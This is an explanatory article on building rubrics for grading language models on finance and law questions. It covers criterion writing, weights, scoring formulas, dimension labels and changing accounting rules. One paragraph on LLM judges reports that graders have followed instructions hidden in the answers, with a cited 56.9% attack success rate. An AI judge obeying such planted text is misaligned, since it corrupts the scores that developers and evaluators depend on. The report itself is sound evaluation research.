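# Designing rubric dimensions for evaluating language models on professional work in finance and law

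## What a rubric is and how it scores a model's answer

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work, with points attached to each. AI researchers use rubrics to measure how well large language models answer questions that bankers, accountants and lawyers face at work. The questions usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set given to many models so that their scores can be compared. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 such questions in finance and law, each with its own rubric, and *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 649 on Chinese law.

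### Why an answer key is not enough

In one PRBench question, a defence lawyer in New Hampshire asks for the best pretrial strategy for a client charged with felony wiretapping. A police officer searched the client's house without a warrant. The client filmed the officer on a phone from the driveway, and the officer arrested him. He faces the wiretapping charge because the video has sound.

A lawyer could attack the charge on free-speech grounds, argue that an on-duty officer in plain view has no reasonable expectation of privacy, or argue that the prosecution must prove that the client knowingly broke the wiretapping statute. Good lawyers would disagree about which argument to lead with. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, calls such answers open-text, meaning free prose for which no key can list every acceptable version. Under German examination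 law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently.

The reasoning matters as well as the result. A prediction that the court will dismiss the charge is of little use to the defence lawyer without the precedents and reasoning behind it, because the prosecutor will contest both. Nagl argues that a rubric that awards points only for results encourages guessing and penalises a candidate who reached a different but defensible result by sound argument.

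Some evaluation methods take less work than a rubric, but each has a known weakness. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but don't test the same skills as written answers. In one experiment that Nagl cites, help from GPT-4 raised law students' performance on multiple-choice questions by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays. Software can measure how many words an answer shares with a reference text, but on legal summaries one common measure correlated with experts' scores at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Experts can also give each answer an overall mark, but their marks can differ widely. For a German mock exam, 15 or 16 correctors marked each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

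### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Disagreement of that sort drove educators towards structured marking. According to *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment*, researchers were calling essay tests unreliable as early as 1912, and the College Board, which runs admission tests for American universities, dropped them in 1941. Educators adopted holistic and analytic scoring as procedures that different markers could apply consistently.

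Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, adapt the educators' categories to language models and arrive at three levels of detail:

- A **holistic** rubric produces one overall mark.
- An **analytic** rubric produces a separate mark for each dimension, such as 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 out of 5 for clarity. A dimension is a named kind of quality.
- An **atomic** rubric breaks the work into many small statements, and the marker decides only whether each one is true of the answer.

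A holistic mark is quick to give but doesn't show what went wrong. Analytic marks narrow down the problem, though two markers may still differ on what separates a 3 from a 4. Atomic criteria leave the marker the least to interpret but take the most work to write.

Current professional benchmarks combine the last two. Experts write atomic criteria and label each one with a dimension. In the rubric for the New Hampshire question, one criterion requires the answer to cite *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision on filming the police, and is labeled legal accuracy. Another requires the argument that an officer has no reasonable expectation of privacy while doing public duties in a place like the client's driveway, and is labeled application of law to the facts. The labels let evaluators add up the points for each dimension separately, but do not affect the overall score. Chen and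 colleagues class PRBench as analytic in their survey, while LexRubric calls it atomic. Both descriptions fit, since "analytic" refers to the labels and "atomic" to the individual criteria.

The criteria are also instance-specific, meaning experts write them for one question and its facts. A PRBench rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, and a LexRubric rubric averages 19. Writing criteria for each question is expensive. The LexRubric team spent about $154,000 annotating 872 questions, some of which it later discarded.

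### Weights, negative criteria and the judge

Some criteria matter more than others, so each carries a weight, the number of points at stake. In PRBench the weight is a whole number from -10 to +10, excluding zero. To make the weights more consistent, Akyürek and colleagues had experts first choose one of six levels of importance and then a number within that level's range. A criterion gets 8 to 10 points if the answer fails without it, 4 to 7 if it makes the answer materially better, and 1 to 3 if it is a welcome extra. The three negative levels mirror these ranges, from minor tangents to errors that make the whole answer invalid or harmful.

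A negative criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight, so an answer that shows the fault loses points. One PRBench example is discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant to the question. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the fault is present. An answer can get at most zero points from such a criterion, as *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, states in its scoring rules.

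A grader then checks each answer against every criterion in its rubric. PRBench has 19,356 criteria and tests 20 models three times each, which requires more than 1.1 million verdicts. That is too many for a panel of lawyers and analysts, so an LLM judge, a second language model, reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. In both PRBench and LexRubric, the judge considers one criterion at a time and returns only a yes or a no. LexRubric uses ordinary code to add up the points, and Nagl recommends doing the same for exams because language models make mistakes in addition.

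LLM judges have other weaknesses. Nagl lists studies in which they gave different verdicts from run to run, favoured long answers, or followed instructions hidden in the answer. In one study of rubric-based graders, attacks using such hidden instructions succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. Small yes-or-no questions leave a judge less to interpret, but they do not make it safe against an answer written to manipulate it.

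### From verdicts to a score

PRBench, LexRubric and most similar benchmarks start from the same formula:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Negative weights count in the top line when the fault is present, and never in the bottom line. A perfect answer therefore scores 1.

In an invented example, a customer pays a software company $120,000 on 1 October for twelve months of online access starting that day. The company's financial year ends on 31 December. The question is how the company should report the payment for that year. The rubric has four criteria, and the last column shows how one answer scores.

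| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives $30,000 as the revenue for the year ended 31 December | +10 | Yes |
| Classes the other $90,000 as a contract liability (service that the company still owes to a customer who has paid) | +6 | No |
| Shows the calculation, three twelfths of $120,000 | +4 | Yes |
| Claims that the company may choose to report the full $120,000 as revenue when the customer pays | -8 | Yes |

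The answer has the right figure and shows how it got there, but it leaves out the liability and adds a false remark about a choice the company does not have. Its score is (10 + 4 - 8) / 20 = 0.30. Without the false remark it would have scored 14 / 20 = 0.70, so the remark removed more than half the credit. A single answer can also score below zero. One containing only the false remark would score -8 / 20 = -0.40.

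Some rubric writers avoid negative weights by turning each fault into a positive criterion that begins "Does not", which changes the scores. With "Does not claim that the company may report the full $120,000" at +8, the positive weights add up to 28, and the same answer scores 14 / 28 = 0.50. A blank page scores 8 / 28, or about 0.29, because it makes no false claims. This problem arose in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically and uses only positive weights. Its writing guide permits "Does not" criteria for likely mistakes, but a later step flags most such criteria for removal because an answer with no content passes them.

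### How to write a criterion

The rules for a good criterion are similar across benchmarks. Akyürek and colleagues list five, and LexRubric adds a sixth, that each criterion should be relevant to the question.

A criterion must be correct about the law or the accounts, because a judge that faithfully applies a mistaken criterion will mark good answers down.

**Atomic.** Each criterion tests one thing, so that a partly right answer earns part of the points.

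A criterion should be **objective**, so that most readers agree on whether an answer meets it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues nine ways in which rubrics fail. It gives the example of awarding ten points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed", words that mean something different to every marker.

A **self-contained** criterion includes everything the judge needs. In Rubricon, the judge sees one criterion and the answer, but not the question. Aich and colleagues show that a plainly worded criterion can still fail to be self-contained. For a task with 30 invoices, "Totals are correct" is useless to a judge who does not have the totals.

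The criteria in a rubric should not overlap, because an answer would gain or lose credit twice for the same point. Together, they should still cover everything a complete answer needs.

Tkachenko and colleagues illustrate the repair with a finance example about the price-earnings multiple (P/E), which is a company's share price divided by its earnings per share.

- Bad: "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x."
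- Better: Gives 22.2 as T-Mobile's price-earnings multiple for the year ended 31 December 2024.

The first version leaves out the company and the year, so a judge could pass an answer that attributed 22.2 to the wrong company. If the question also asks about AT&T, whose multiple was 13.3, that figure needs its own criterion. Otherwise an answer with one right multiple and one wrong one gets no credit. Tkachenko and colleagues allow an exception for facts that are useful only together, such as the latitude and longitude of a place.

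Experts find these rules hard to follow. The LexRubric paper includes a scored answer about a car claimed by three creditors: a garage that kept it over an unpaid repair bill, a lender with a registered mortgage, and another lender who had received it as a pledge. One criterion requires the answer both to cite Article 456 of the Chinese Civil Code and to put the garage's claim first. The answer put the garage first but cited no article, so it got no points for that criterion. It then got 8 points under a second criterion for putting the garage first. The first criterion is therefore not atomic, and it overlaps with the second. PRBench has similar cases. One of its finance rubrics gives 10 points to an answer that names all four steps in a list, and none to an answer that names only three.

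The rule against overlap is also not clear-cut. The car rubric gives 10 points for the correct order of the creditors and subtracts points for a reversed order, so an answer that reverses the order loses points twice. A strict reading of the rule forbids this, but there is a decent case for it. An answer that omits the order loses only the 10 points, while one that confidently gives the wrong order also takes the penalty, and a client who acts on the wrong order is worse off than one who has to ask again.

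Not everyone agrees that verdicts should be yes or no. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has the judge choose between yes, part and no, and warns rubric writers against criteria so mechanical that "part" never applies. Nagl finds that judges and experts agree more on yes-or-no verdicts, but attributes some of this agreement to the loss of information.

### Agreement and validity

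Researchers usually report agreement between two judges as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the judges agree on 80% of criteria and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.80 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, such as that a model gives sound tax advice.

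Judges can agree closely on scores even when a rubric doesn't measure what it is meant to. Aich and colleagues describe a rubric for a decision memo that awards 5 points for the correct file name, 5 for clear headings, 5 for reporting one statistic, and 1 for the right recommendation. Two judges would rarely disagree about those points, yet a memo with the wrong recommendation could still score 15 out of 16.

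## How the dimensions of a professional rubric are chosen

Dimension labels don't change the overall score, but they help explain why a model scored 0.4 and what to fix first. A developer may give the model better legal sources if the labels show it is weak on legal accuracy, or change its training if they show it is weak on following instructions. That work is wasted if the labels are misleading.

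### PRBench's eleven dimensions

Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals to write the 600 finance questions and 500 law questions in PRBench. The lawyers hold a JD (the American law degree) or its equivalent elsewhere. The finance specialists have a master's degree, a CFA charter (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. Both groups wrote questions that they or their clients would really ask, and the organisers discouraged exam-style questions. In about 30% of the tasks, the expert first discusses the problem with a model over several turns, and the rubric covers only the final reply.

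The expert who wrote a question also wrote its rubric. A second expert then reviewed and edited the work, and software checked the criteria against the writing rules. The result was 10,264 criteria in finance and 9,092 in law, 19,356 in all. Each belongs to one of these dimensions:

- Both domains: Handling Uncertainty, Practical Utility, Supplemental Insight, Instruction Following
- Finance only: Financial Accuracy, Process Transparency & Auditability, Risk & Regulatory Disclosure
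- Law only: Legal Accuracy, Application of Law to the Facts, Procedural Correctness, Risk & Ethical Disclosure

Finance therefore has seven dimensions and law has eight. Akyürek and colleagues write in the preprint that the two domains share five, but they name only the four above. Four must be right, because 4 shared dimensions, 3 specific to finance and 4 specific to law add up to the total of 11 they give elsewhere.

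### Four benchmarks side by side

Other teams have chosen their dimensions differently. LexRubric uses six dimensions for all its questions on Chinese law. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also on Chinese law, contains 60 consultations with members of the public, 750 case analyses and 40 legal documents to draft. It defines six general dimensions, then scores each type of task under its own headings. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses only three categories for 80 long assignments in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry.

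Each row of the table groups dimensions that test roughly the same thing. The row headings do not come from the benchmarks, and some of the matches are only approximate.

| Quality tested | PRBench | LexRubric: dimensions | LexRubric: consensus standards | PLawBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts and rules | Financial Accuracy; Legal Accuracy | Legal Accuracy | Cross-jurisdiction adaptation | Legal Knowledge Application | Extraction |
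| Reasoning | Process Transparency & Auditability (finance); Application of Law to the Facts (law) | Reasoning & Logic | Response depth and legal reasoning | Legal Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Procedure | Procedural Correctness (law) | – | Emergency legal procedure guidance | Procedural & Strategic Awareness | – |
| Missing or unclear facts | Handling Uncertainty | – | Information seeking; responses under uncertainty | Issue & Fact Identification | – |
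| A usable result | Practical Utility | – | Legal document handling | Claim & Outcome Construction | – |
| Risk and ethics | Risk & Regulatory Disclosure (finance); Risk & Ethical Disclosure (law) | Ethics & Safety | Ethics and safety | Professional Norms & Compliance | – |
| Points beyond the main one | Supplemental Insight | Completeness | – | – | – |
| Instructions and presentation | Instruction Following | Task Compliance; Clarity & Structure | Communication customization | – | Style |

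LexRubric has two columns because its experts worked in two stages. Before writing any rubrics, they agreed on eight consensus standards, which are rules for situations that recur in legal questions. Each standard divides its situation into a few cases and describes a good answer for each. For example, the standard on emergencies separates clear emergencies, possible emergencies and questions with no urgency, and the standard on communication separates lawyers from lay readers.

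Suppose a user asks whether it is too late to appeal but doesn't give the date of the judgment. Under the standard on information seeking, a good answer asks for a missing fact that the law depends on. The expert can turn that into a criterion for this question, such as "Asks when the court served the judgment", and add others about the law of appeals. The standard helps the expert decide what to require, while the dimension only determines which score the points count towards.

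### Why the lists differ

Much of the difference between finance and law rubrics comes from professional norms. PRBench's auditability dimension rewards formulas, references and supporting data that let another professional reproduce or challenge an answer, as an auditor would. A separate dimension for procedure is more useful in law, because a court may refuse to hear a good argument filed after the deadline.

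Shi and colleagues took their three types of task from a 2005 book on lawyers' work, which has chapters on interviewing, case management and drafting. Their approach to the dimensions comes from risk management, including the European Union's AI Act. Under this approach, evaluators should judge an error by the task, the context and the people it affects. Shi and colleagues consider accuracy alone too narrow a measure because advice can state the law correctly and still harm a client by omitting a necessary procedural step.

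The choice of dimensions also depends on who is asking the questions. Non-experts are the users in 26% of PRBench's finance questions and 47% of its law questions, and its Instruction Following dimension partly assesses whether the answer suits the reader's expertise. ProfBench's assignments are the kind a professional would give a junior colleague, who would return a report of several pages. ProfBench has no category for risk disclosure. Of its criteria, 62.9% assess reasoning, 34.1% extraction of information and 3.0% style.

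LexRubric shows the effect within a single benchmark, which includes 473 consultations drawn from real legal queries and 176 exam questions. Its Ethics & Safety dimension has 489 criteria for the consultations and 11 for the exam questions. The consultations have about six times as many criteria overall, which explains only a small part of the gap. They also need more Ethics & Safety criteria because someone about to act on legal advice needs warnings that an examiner doesn't.

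Observed failures also shape the lists of dimensions, but they shape individual criteria more. Clients leave out facts, hide awkward ones, or say that someone "defrauded" them when the legal elements of fraud are missing. PLawBench's consultations reproduce these problems, and each criterion names a decisive fact that the client left out and the model has to ask about.

Chen and colleagues tried their draft LexRubric rubrics on three Qwen3 models of different sizes. They flagged a rubric if a weaker model clearly outscored a stronger one, or if the scores barely differed. An AI system then helped find and repair faults, experts approved the changes, and the team dropped questions that still did not distinguish the models. This catches vague criteria, but it could remove a sound question on which the larger model does worse.

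Some of the lists have a common source. PRBench and LexRubric both cite HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, as a model. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gives HealthBench's five dimensions as accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following. Four of them have close counterparts in LexRubric, a framework for Chinese law.

It is harder to find out how experts settled on a final list. Akyürek and colleagues write only that they worked with domain experts to identify the dimensions. They don't describe a workshop, a vote or any dimensions the experts rejected. A team adapting the list to insurance or tax would have to guess why, for instance, procedure has its own dimension in law and clarity does not.

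### Four tests for a set of dimensions

The rules against gaps and overlaps among criteria apply to dimensions too. Dimension labels also need to make clear where each criterion belongs and produce a diagnosis that someone can act on.

A catch-all dimension makes it easy to give nearly every criterion a label. Supplemental Insight in PRBench, for example, covers relevant information, steps and exceptions beyond the main question. However, a developer can tell from a low score on this dimension only that answers omit things, not what they omit.

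LexRubric has no separate dimension for handling missing facts and uncertainty, although two of its consensus standards deal with them. Its definition of Legal Accuracy mentions uncertainty, and overconfident advice falls under Ethics & Safety. Experts can also write criteria about uncertainty, and these count towards the total score. But the six dimension scores don't show how well a model copes when the user leaves out facts.

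When the definitions of dimensions overlap, a rubric can penalize the same mistake more than once. Three of PRBench's eight law dimensions mention jurisdiction. Legal Accuracy includes identifying the applicable law, Procedural Correctness includes rules specific to the jurisdiction, and Instruction Following includes matching the jurisdiction in the question. Suppose a user asks about Texas and gets an answer based on California law. An expert who works through the dimensions one by one might write a criterion for this mistake under all three, and the answer would lose points three times.

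Two experts working separately should assign a criterion to the same dimension. PRBench's legal definitions help by including questions for the labeler to ask. For Procedural Correctness, the question is whether the response follows "the official rules of how this is done". Wang and colleagues let a criterion have more than one type, so labelers don't have to choose, but a single omission can then count against a model in two categories.

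Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts review the criteria, and the experts endorsed 93.9% of them. The review covered whether each criterion was well made, accurate and relevant, but not whether it had the right label. Two experts could check the labels with little extra work by each labeling the same 200 criteria. Any pair of dimensions they often confused would need to be merged or defined more clearly.

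A worked example from PLawBench shows what a useful diagnosis looks like. A couple divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home and keep their public rental housing, but went on living together. They later disagreed over lottery winnings. One model's answer scored as follows:

| Heading | Points |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 of 10 |
| Case facts | 10 of 20 |
| Analysis | 24 of 30 |
| Statutes | 5 of 20 |
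| Total | 49 of 80 |

The answer correctly concluded that each partner owns half of the winnings. It left out the reason for the divorce, and it cited one required Civil Code article but missed another. A developer could not learn any of this from the total of 49, but the breakdown shows that the model needs better access to statutes more than help reaching a conclusion.

### When a label misleads

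A breakdown is useful only if its labels are right, and the LexRubric case of the car with three creditors shows how they can be wrong. The answer correctly ranked the garage first, the mortgage second and the pledge third. It earned 26 points, 10 of them for this order. Separate criteria cover the articles of the Civil Code.

LexRubric counts the 10 points for the correct order under Task Compliance, which it defines as staying relevant to the question, following instructions and using the required format. But a model has to know the law of secured lending to get the order right. A model that put the registered mortgage first would lose the 10 points even though it had followed the user's instructions.

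Another published LexRubric example splits a single conclusion between two dimensions. A courier leaves a parcel at the wrong door, and the man who finds it opens it in good faith but later refuses to give it back. The model is asked whether he commits fraud. Correctly answering that he doesn't earns 7 points under Task Compliance but none under Legal Accuracy, where calling the refusal fraud loses 5 points. In a third example, about an alleged loan, the main conclusion counts under Reasoning & Logic.

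This changes what both scores mean. Task Compliance now measures both whether the model did what the user asked and whether it was right about the law. Legal Accuracy leaves out some of the most important legal statements in an answer, so citations and supporting rules make up more of what it measures. GPT-5.2 scored 78% on Task Compliance and 38% on Legal Accuracy. It may follow instructions well but be weak on Chinese law, or it may often reach the right conclusion without citing the articles that the experts wanted. We can't tell from the two scores which explanation is right.

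The experts' choice is defensible because the user asked for an order of payment, so an answer without one would fail the task however learned it was. But splitting the criterion would be clearer. "Ranks all three creditors" could be worth 2 points under Task Compliance, and "Places the garage first, the registered mortgage second and the pledge third" could be worth 8 under Legal Accuracy. An answer with the wrong order would then get 2 points for ranking the creditors and none for legal accuracy. An answer with no order would still miss both criteria, so the split doesn't make the two scores fully independent.

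PRBench has the same problem as LexRubric. Its published finance example asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. One criterion requires the correct order for drawing on different kinds of secured borrowing. Its 7 points count under Practical Utility, although a bank would probably call the wrong order a financial mistake. In that rubric, Practical Utility accounts for 75 of the 124 available points and Financial Accuracy for 10.

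One ProfBench criterion requires the response to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. ProfBench classifies this as reasoning, though it reads like a fact that the model could have copied from a report.

### Who should write the criteria

Labels are easier to apply when the criteria are well written, and the benchmarks differ in who does the writing. For ProfBench, Wang and colleagues relied on experts alone and banned language models at every stage. Each of the 38 annotators spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, writing 15 to 60 criteria with a justification for each. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. Wang and colleagues present the figure as evidence of strict reviewing, but it also suggests that knowing finance or physics well does not guarantee skill at writing criteria.

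Consensus standards address another weakness, disagreement between good lawyers about what to require. One lawyer may expect every answer to a lay reader to ask about missing facts, while another may accept a stated assumption. LexRubric's experts settled such points in advance, then several wrote rubrics for the same question and merged them. Chen and colleagues did not compare rubrics written with and without the standards, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

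Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *FinAutoRubric* that expert rubrics in finance go out of date as companies publish new figures, and that every institution has its own rules on evidence and risk. They tried having models do most of the writing. Experts write general guidance once, models use it to draft a bank of reusable criteria for 200 kinds of task, such as comparing company valuations, and the experts screen the entries.

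For a new question, the system works in steps:

1. One model separates the type of task from the particulars, such as the company and the dates, and looks for a match in the bank.
2. A writer model researches the expected figures and drafts the rubric, with a source or a calculation behind every figure.
3. A reviewer model from a different company reopens the sources and repeats the calculations.
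4. Ordinary code enforces fixed rules, including one that more than half the points must go to what the user asked for. If a draft keeps failing, a person steps in.

To test the results, Lee and colleagues took 45 questions from three finance benchmarks with expert rubrics. Three in-house analysts compared each question's expert rubric with the generated one, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would rather grade with. They chose the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert rubric in 21, with 7 ties.

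Some expert rubrics gave points for facts nobody asked for. Others spread points evenly over the steps of a calculation, so an answer that stopped halfway could earn half the credit. Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained errors, including one that listed a drop in 2024 revenue for two Intel divisions whose revenue had grown.

The analysts also found faults in the generated rubrics. One rubric gave half the points for a new chief executive's name and start date, although the question was mostly about how the share price reacted to the appointment. The analysts disagreed with each other about how to grade. One usually wanted credit for every step of a calculation, while another wanted most of the points on the final answer, so no rubric could have satisfied both.

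The result is strong, but questions from in-house analysts also went into building the task bank, so the generated rubrics may suit that group's habits. Analysts at another firm might be less satisfied with them.

Dhole and Agichtein found much less encouraging results for models without such help. They asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, to write rubrics for health questions and compared its rubrics with physicians' rubrics. Without examples, the model wrote sensible but generic criteria. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The model's rubric covered urgency and transfer to a hospital but missed details in the physicians' rubric, such as working with the staff on site while waiting for transport.

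Giving the model example rubrics for similar questions reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no close match from 56% to 41%, and brought scores from the generated rubrics closer to scores from the physicians' rubrics. It also made the generated rubrics more repetitive. For example, a rubric might reward advice to transfer the patient and separately penalise its absence.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dhole and Agichtein tested a small model on medical questions, with little support. Lee and colleagues tested much stronger models in finance and also found that a single unaided request worked badly. On one benchmark, a rubric written in one go contained 32.5% of the experts' criteria with the right expected values, against 60.8% for the full system. Removing the bank of tasks lowered the full system's figure to 56.0%, and removing the reviews lowered it to 41.9%.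 Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reviewing the drafts, which is expensive but doesn't need an expert for each question.

In FinAutoRubric, the writer model gives every item a type, such as a number or an analytical judgment. The item's type and its role in the answer determine which of the four reported dimensions (Quantitative, Factual, Judgment and Support) it belongs to. This leaves less room for arguments about where to place an item. But the labels mostly describe how a judge checks an item, so a client can't tell from them whether a model warns about risk.

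### Fixed or task-specific dimensions

The main argument for a fixed list of dimensions is that it allows comparison across tasks. LexRubric uses the same six dimensions throughout, so it can show whether a model reasons better in exams than in consultations. PLawBench's published results can't show this, because they report case analysis by conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes, drafting by whether the document is for a plaintiff or a defendant, and consultation as a single score.

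Chen and colleagues list PLawBench as having no unified framework, while Shi and colleagues describe their six dimensions as unified. These descriptions differ because Shi and colleagues used the dimensions to design the rubrics but not in the results.

Shi and colleagues also argue against fixed lists, criticising PRBench for relying on a general-purpose framework that doesn't fit the way lawyers reason. In PLawBench's more complex case analyses, an answer gets credit for its reasoning only if the steps come in a correct logical order. That rule would make no sense for a consultation, where the model's job is to ask good questions. The two tasks seem to call on different abilities. Ernie 5.0 scored 63% on case analysis and 28% on consultation, a difference that an average "reasoning" score would hide.

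Dhole and Agichtein compared broad and question-specific criteria by having several language models choose between a physician's reply to a health question and a bad one. The models used no rubric, HealthBench's five dimensions, 37 criteria shared across many questions, or criteria written for that question. They chose most accurately with the question-specific criteria. With the broader criteria, they often decided that both replies met them, which produced ties.

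The test was somewhat easy, though, because Dhole and Agichtein created the bad replies by telling a model to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions. Criteria about the right question should catch such replies easily. A reply that stays on topic but contains a subtle mistake would be a harder test, and closer to what goes wrong in law and finance.

PRBench and LexRubric both group question-specific criteria under a fixed list of dimensions. The judge therefore never has to decide whether an answer is "accurate" in general, and readers can still compare scores across tasks.

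Those comparisons need care because the same label can cover different things. Completeness accounts for 13% of the criteria in LexRubric's consultations and 5% in its exam questions. Ethics & Safety can barely be compared, because the exam questions have only 11 criteria for it, so at most 11 of the 176 questions can test it. Chen and colleagues also leave a question out of a dimension's average when it has no positive criterion in that dimension, so the overall Ethics & Safety score is in effect a score for consultations.

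A third level can recover some of the detail. Akyürek and colleagues used software to group PRBench's criteria by the ability each requires, with smaller groups inside larger ones. Within Risk & Regulatory Disclosure, for example, one branch narrows from general compliance to rules against international tax avoidance. In a legal group on corporate and international tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. This grouping gives developers a specific weakness to work on, such as international tax law, without adding a tax dimension to a list that also has to work for criminal defence.

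## Accuracy against accounting standards and law

PRBench puts arithmetic, facts and accounting principles under a single finance dimension, Financial Accuracy. For law, it has separate dimensions for stating the law, applying it to the client's facts and following procedure.

For Financial Accuracy, Akyürek and colleagues require correct mathematics and facts, and correct use of principles such as the time value of money (a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year) and materiality (an item matters if leaving it out could change a reader's decision). An answer should also avoid contradictions and generally align with "GAAP or IFRS standards". GAAP here means US generally accepted accounting principles, and IFRS means International Financial Reporting Standards, which companies in most other countries use. Under this wording, an answer can follow either set of standards where the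 two disagree.

### One project, two profits

Suppose a manufacturer, Alder Pumps, spends $10 million developing a new pump in 2026: $4 million before the project meets the IFRS conditions for capitalising development costs, and $6 million afterwards. Capitalising a cost means recording it as an asset and spreading it over later years (amortisation), while expensing it means subtracting it from profit immediately. Alder's profit before these costs is $15 million, and the example leaves out amortisation and tax.

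The IFRS rule is in International Accounting Standard 38. According to IAS Plus' summary of the standard, *IAS 38 — Intangible Assets*, a company expenses all its research costs and capitalises development costs only after establishing that the product is technically and commercially feasible. It must also intend to finish the product, be able to do so, and show how the product will bring in money. It can't later capitalise a cost it has expensed. Alder therefore expenses the first $4 million and capitalises the other $6 million.

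US GAAP is simpler here. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) explains that under ASC 730, the US rules on research and development, companies expense these costs as they incur them. Alder would subtract the whole $10 million from this year's profit.

| $ million | IFRS | US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before development costs | 15 | 15 |
| Development costs expensed in 2026 | 4 | 10 |
| Profit | 11 | 5 |
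| Development asset at year end | 6 | 0 |

A judge who checked only whether an answer aligned with "GAAP or IFRS" would have to accept a profit of either $11 million or $5 million, regardless of which rules Alder follows. The judge might even accept an answer that reports a profit of $5 million and an asset of $6 million. Each figure is right under one framework, but together they count the same $6 million twice, as a cost and as an asset.

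The "or" does little harm in PRBench itself, because the definition only helps experts decide which criteria belong under Financial Accuracy. It becomes a problem when someone copies the definition into a criterion or gives it to a judge as the marking standard.

Even "US GAAP" can be too vague, because PwC notes separate US rules for software that a company sells and software that it uses itself, and KPMG adds films, websites and cloud computing. If Alder were developing software instead of a pump, its profit under US GAAP might not be $5 million. The two frameworks also differ in other areas, such as provisions for lawsuits.

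### What a financial criterion must name

A criterion for Alder's profit, like the one for T-Mobile's price-earnings multiple, has to name the entity and the date. It also has to specify the accounting framework and a tolerance for rounding.

- Bad: "Calculates the profit correctly under GAAP or IFRS."
- Better: "Gives $11 million as the Alder group's profit for the year ended 31 December 2026 under IFRS. Accept $10.95 million to $11.05 million."

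A company's name may not be enough to identify the right figure, because its filings contain many versions of the same item, such as revenue for the group, for one division and for last year. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) examines the scoring of a contest on errors in financial filings. In that contest, the hard part of finding the right number is choosing among several that the structure of the filing makes equally valid. A model that picks the wrong one can give the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

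A tolerance should excuse rounding but not a different accounting treatment. If the correct figure were $11 million and the expert allowed 5% either way, the criterion would accept anything from $10.45 million to $11.55 million. An answer that wrongly expensed an extra $500,000 would give $10.5 million and pass.

When the user doesn't say which framework applies, the expert can accept either $11 million under IFRS or $5 million under US GAAP, as long as the framework is named. Credit for asking which one applies belongs under Handling Uncertainty.

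The Alder example also leaves out the hardest step by stating when the project met the IFRS conditions, which a real company would have to decide. The standard, as published by the IFRS Foundation, requires companies to use judgement about how certain the future benefits are. ACCA, an accountants' professional body, says the conditions give management considerable scope to choose between expensing and capitalising. However, there is some evidence against wide variation in practice. In March 2025 the committee that interprets IFRS found no material diversity in how companies account for research and development, but it was answering a question about climate programmes, so the finding may not hold for every industry.

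A single expected profit is too narrow if two careful accountants could put the date a month apart. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) addresses this problem in grading spreadsheet financial models built by AI agents. Two sound models can use different revenue forecasts and discount rates, so the grading system, GAUGE, applies exact checks only where there is one right answer, such as whether the financial statements link up correctly. For figures that depend on judgement, it checks whether they fall within a range observed in professional practice. For Alder, an exact check could confirm that the expensed and capitalised amounts add up to $10 million, and a range check could cover how that total is split between them. However, a range drawn from practice only shows what analysts usually do, and they may all be too optimistic.

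### When the rules change

A criterion that is correct when an expert writes it can be wrong two years later. In 2025, for example, the US standard-setter changed the rules for capitalising the cost of software that a company develops for its own use. According to KPMG, the new rules become compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, but a company may adopt them earlier. Until then, two US companies with identical costs can properly report different profits. The criterion therefore has to specify the framework, the year and whether the company adopted the new rules early.

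Accounting practice can change even when the wording of the rules doesn't. In March 2021, the IFRS interpretations committee concluded that companies that pay to customise software running on a supplier's computers often have no asset to record, because they don't control the software. The committee didn't change the standard, so an expert who wrote a criterion in 2020 and later checked it only against the standard's numbered paragraphs could miss the decision.

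An out-of-date rubric is especially unfair to newer models, because a model that gives the current rule scores lower than an older model that repeats the old one.

The simplest way to protect a criterion from rule changes is to put a date in both the question and the criterion. The correct profit for 2026 under the 2026 rules doesn't change. However, a benchmark of dated questions gradually becomes a test of historical rules. *JFinBench* (2026) avoids this by drawing new questions from the latest Japanese tax and accounting exams, although scores from different years are then harder to compare.

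When an expert corrects a criterion, Nagl recommends saving a new version of the rubric and regrading every answer on the changed criteria. Regrading takes little work if the benchmark has kept its models' answers, because the judge only has to repeat the affected verdicts.

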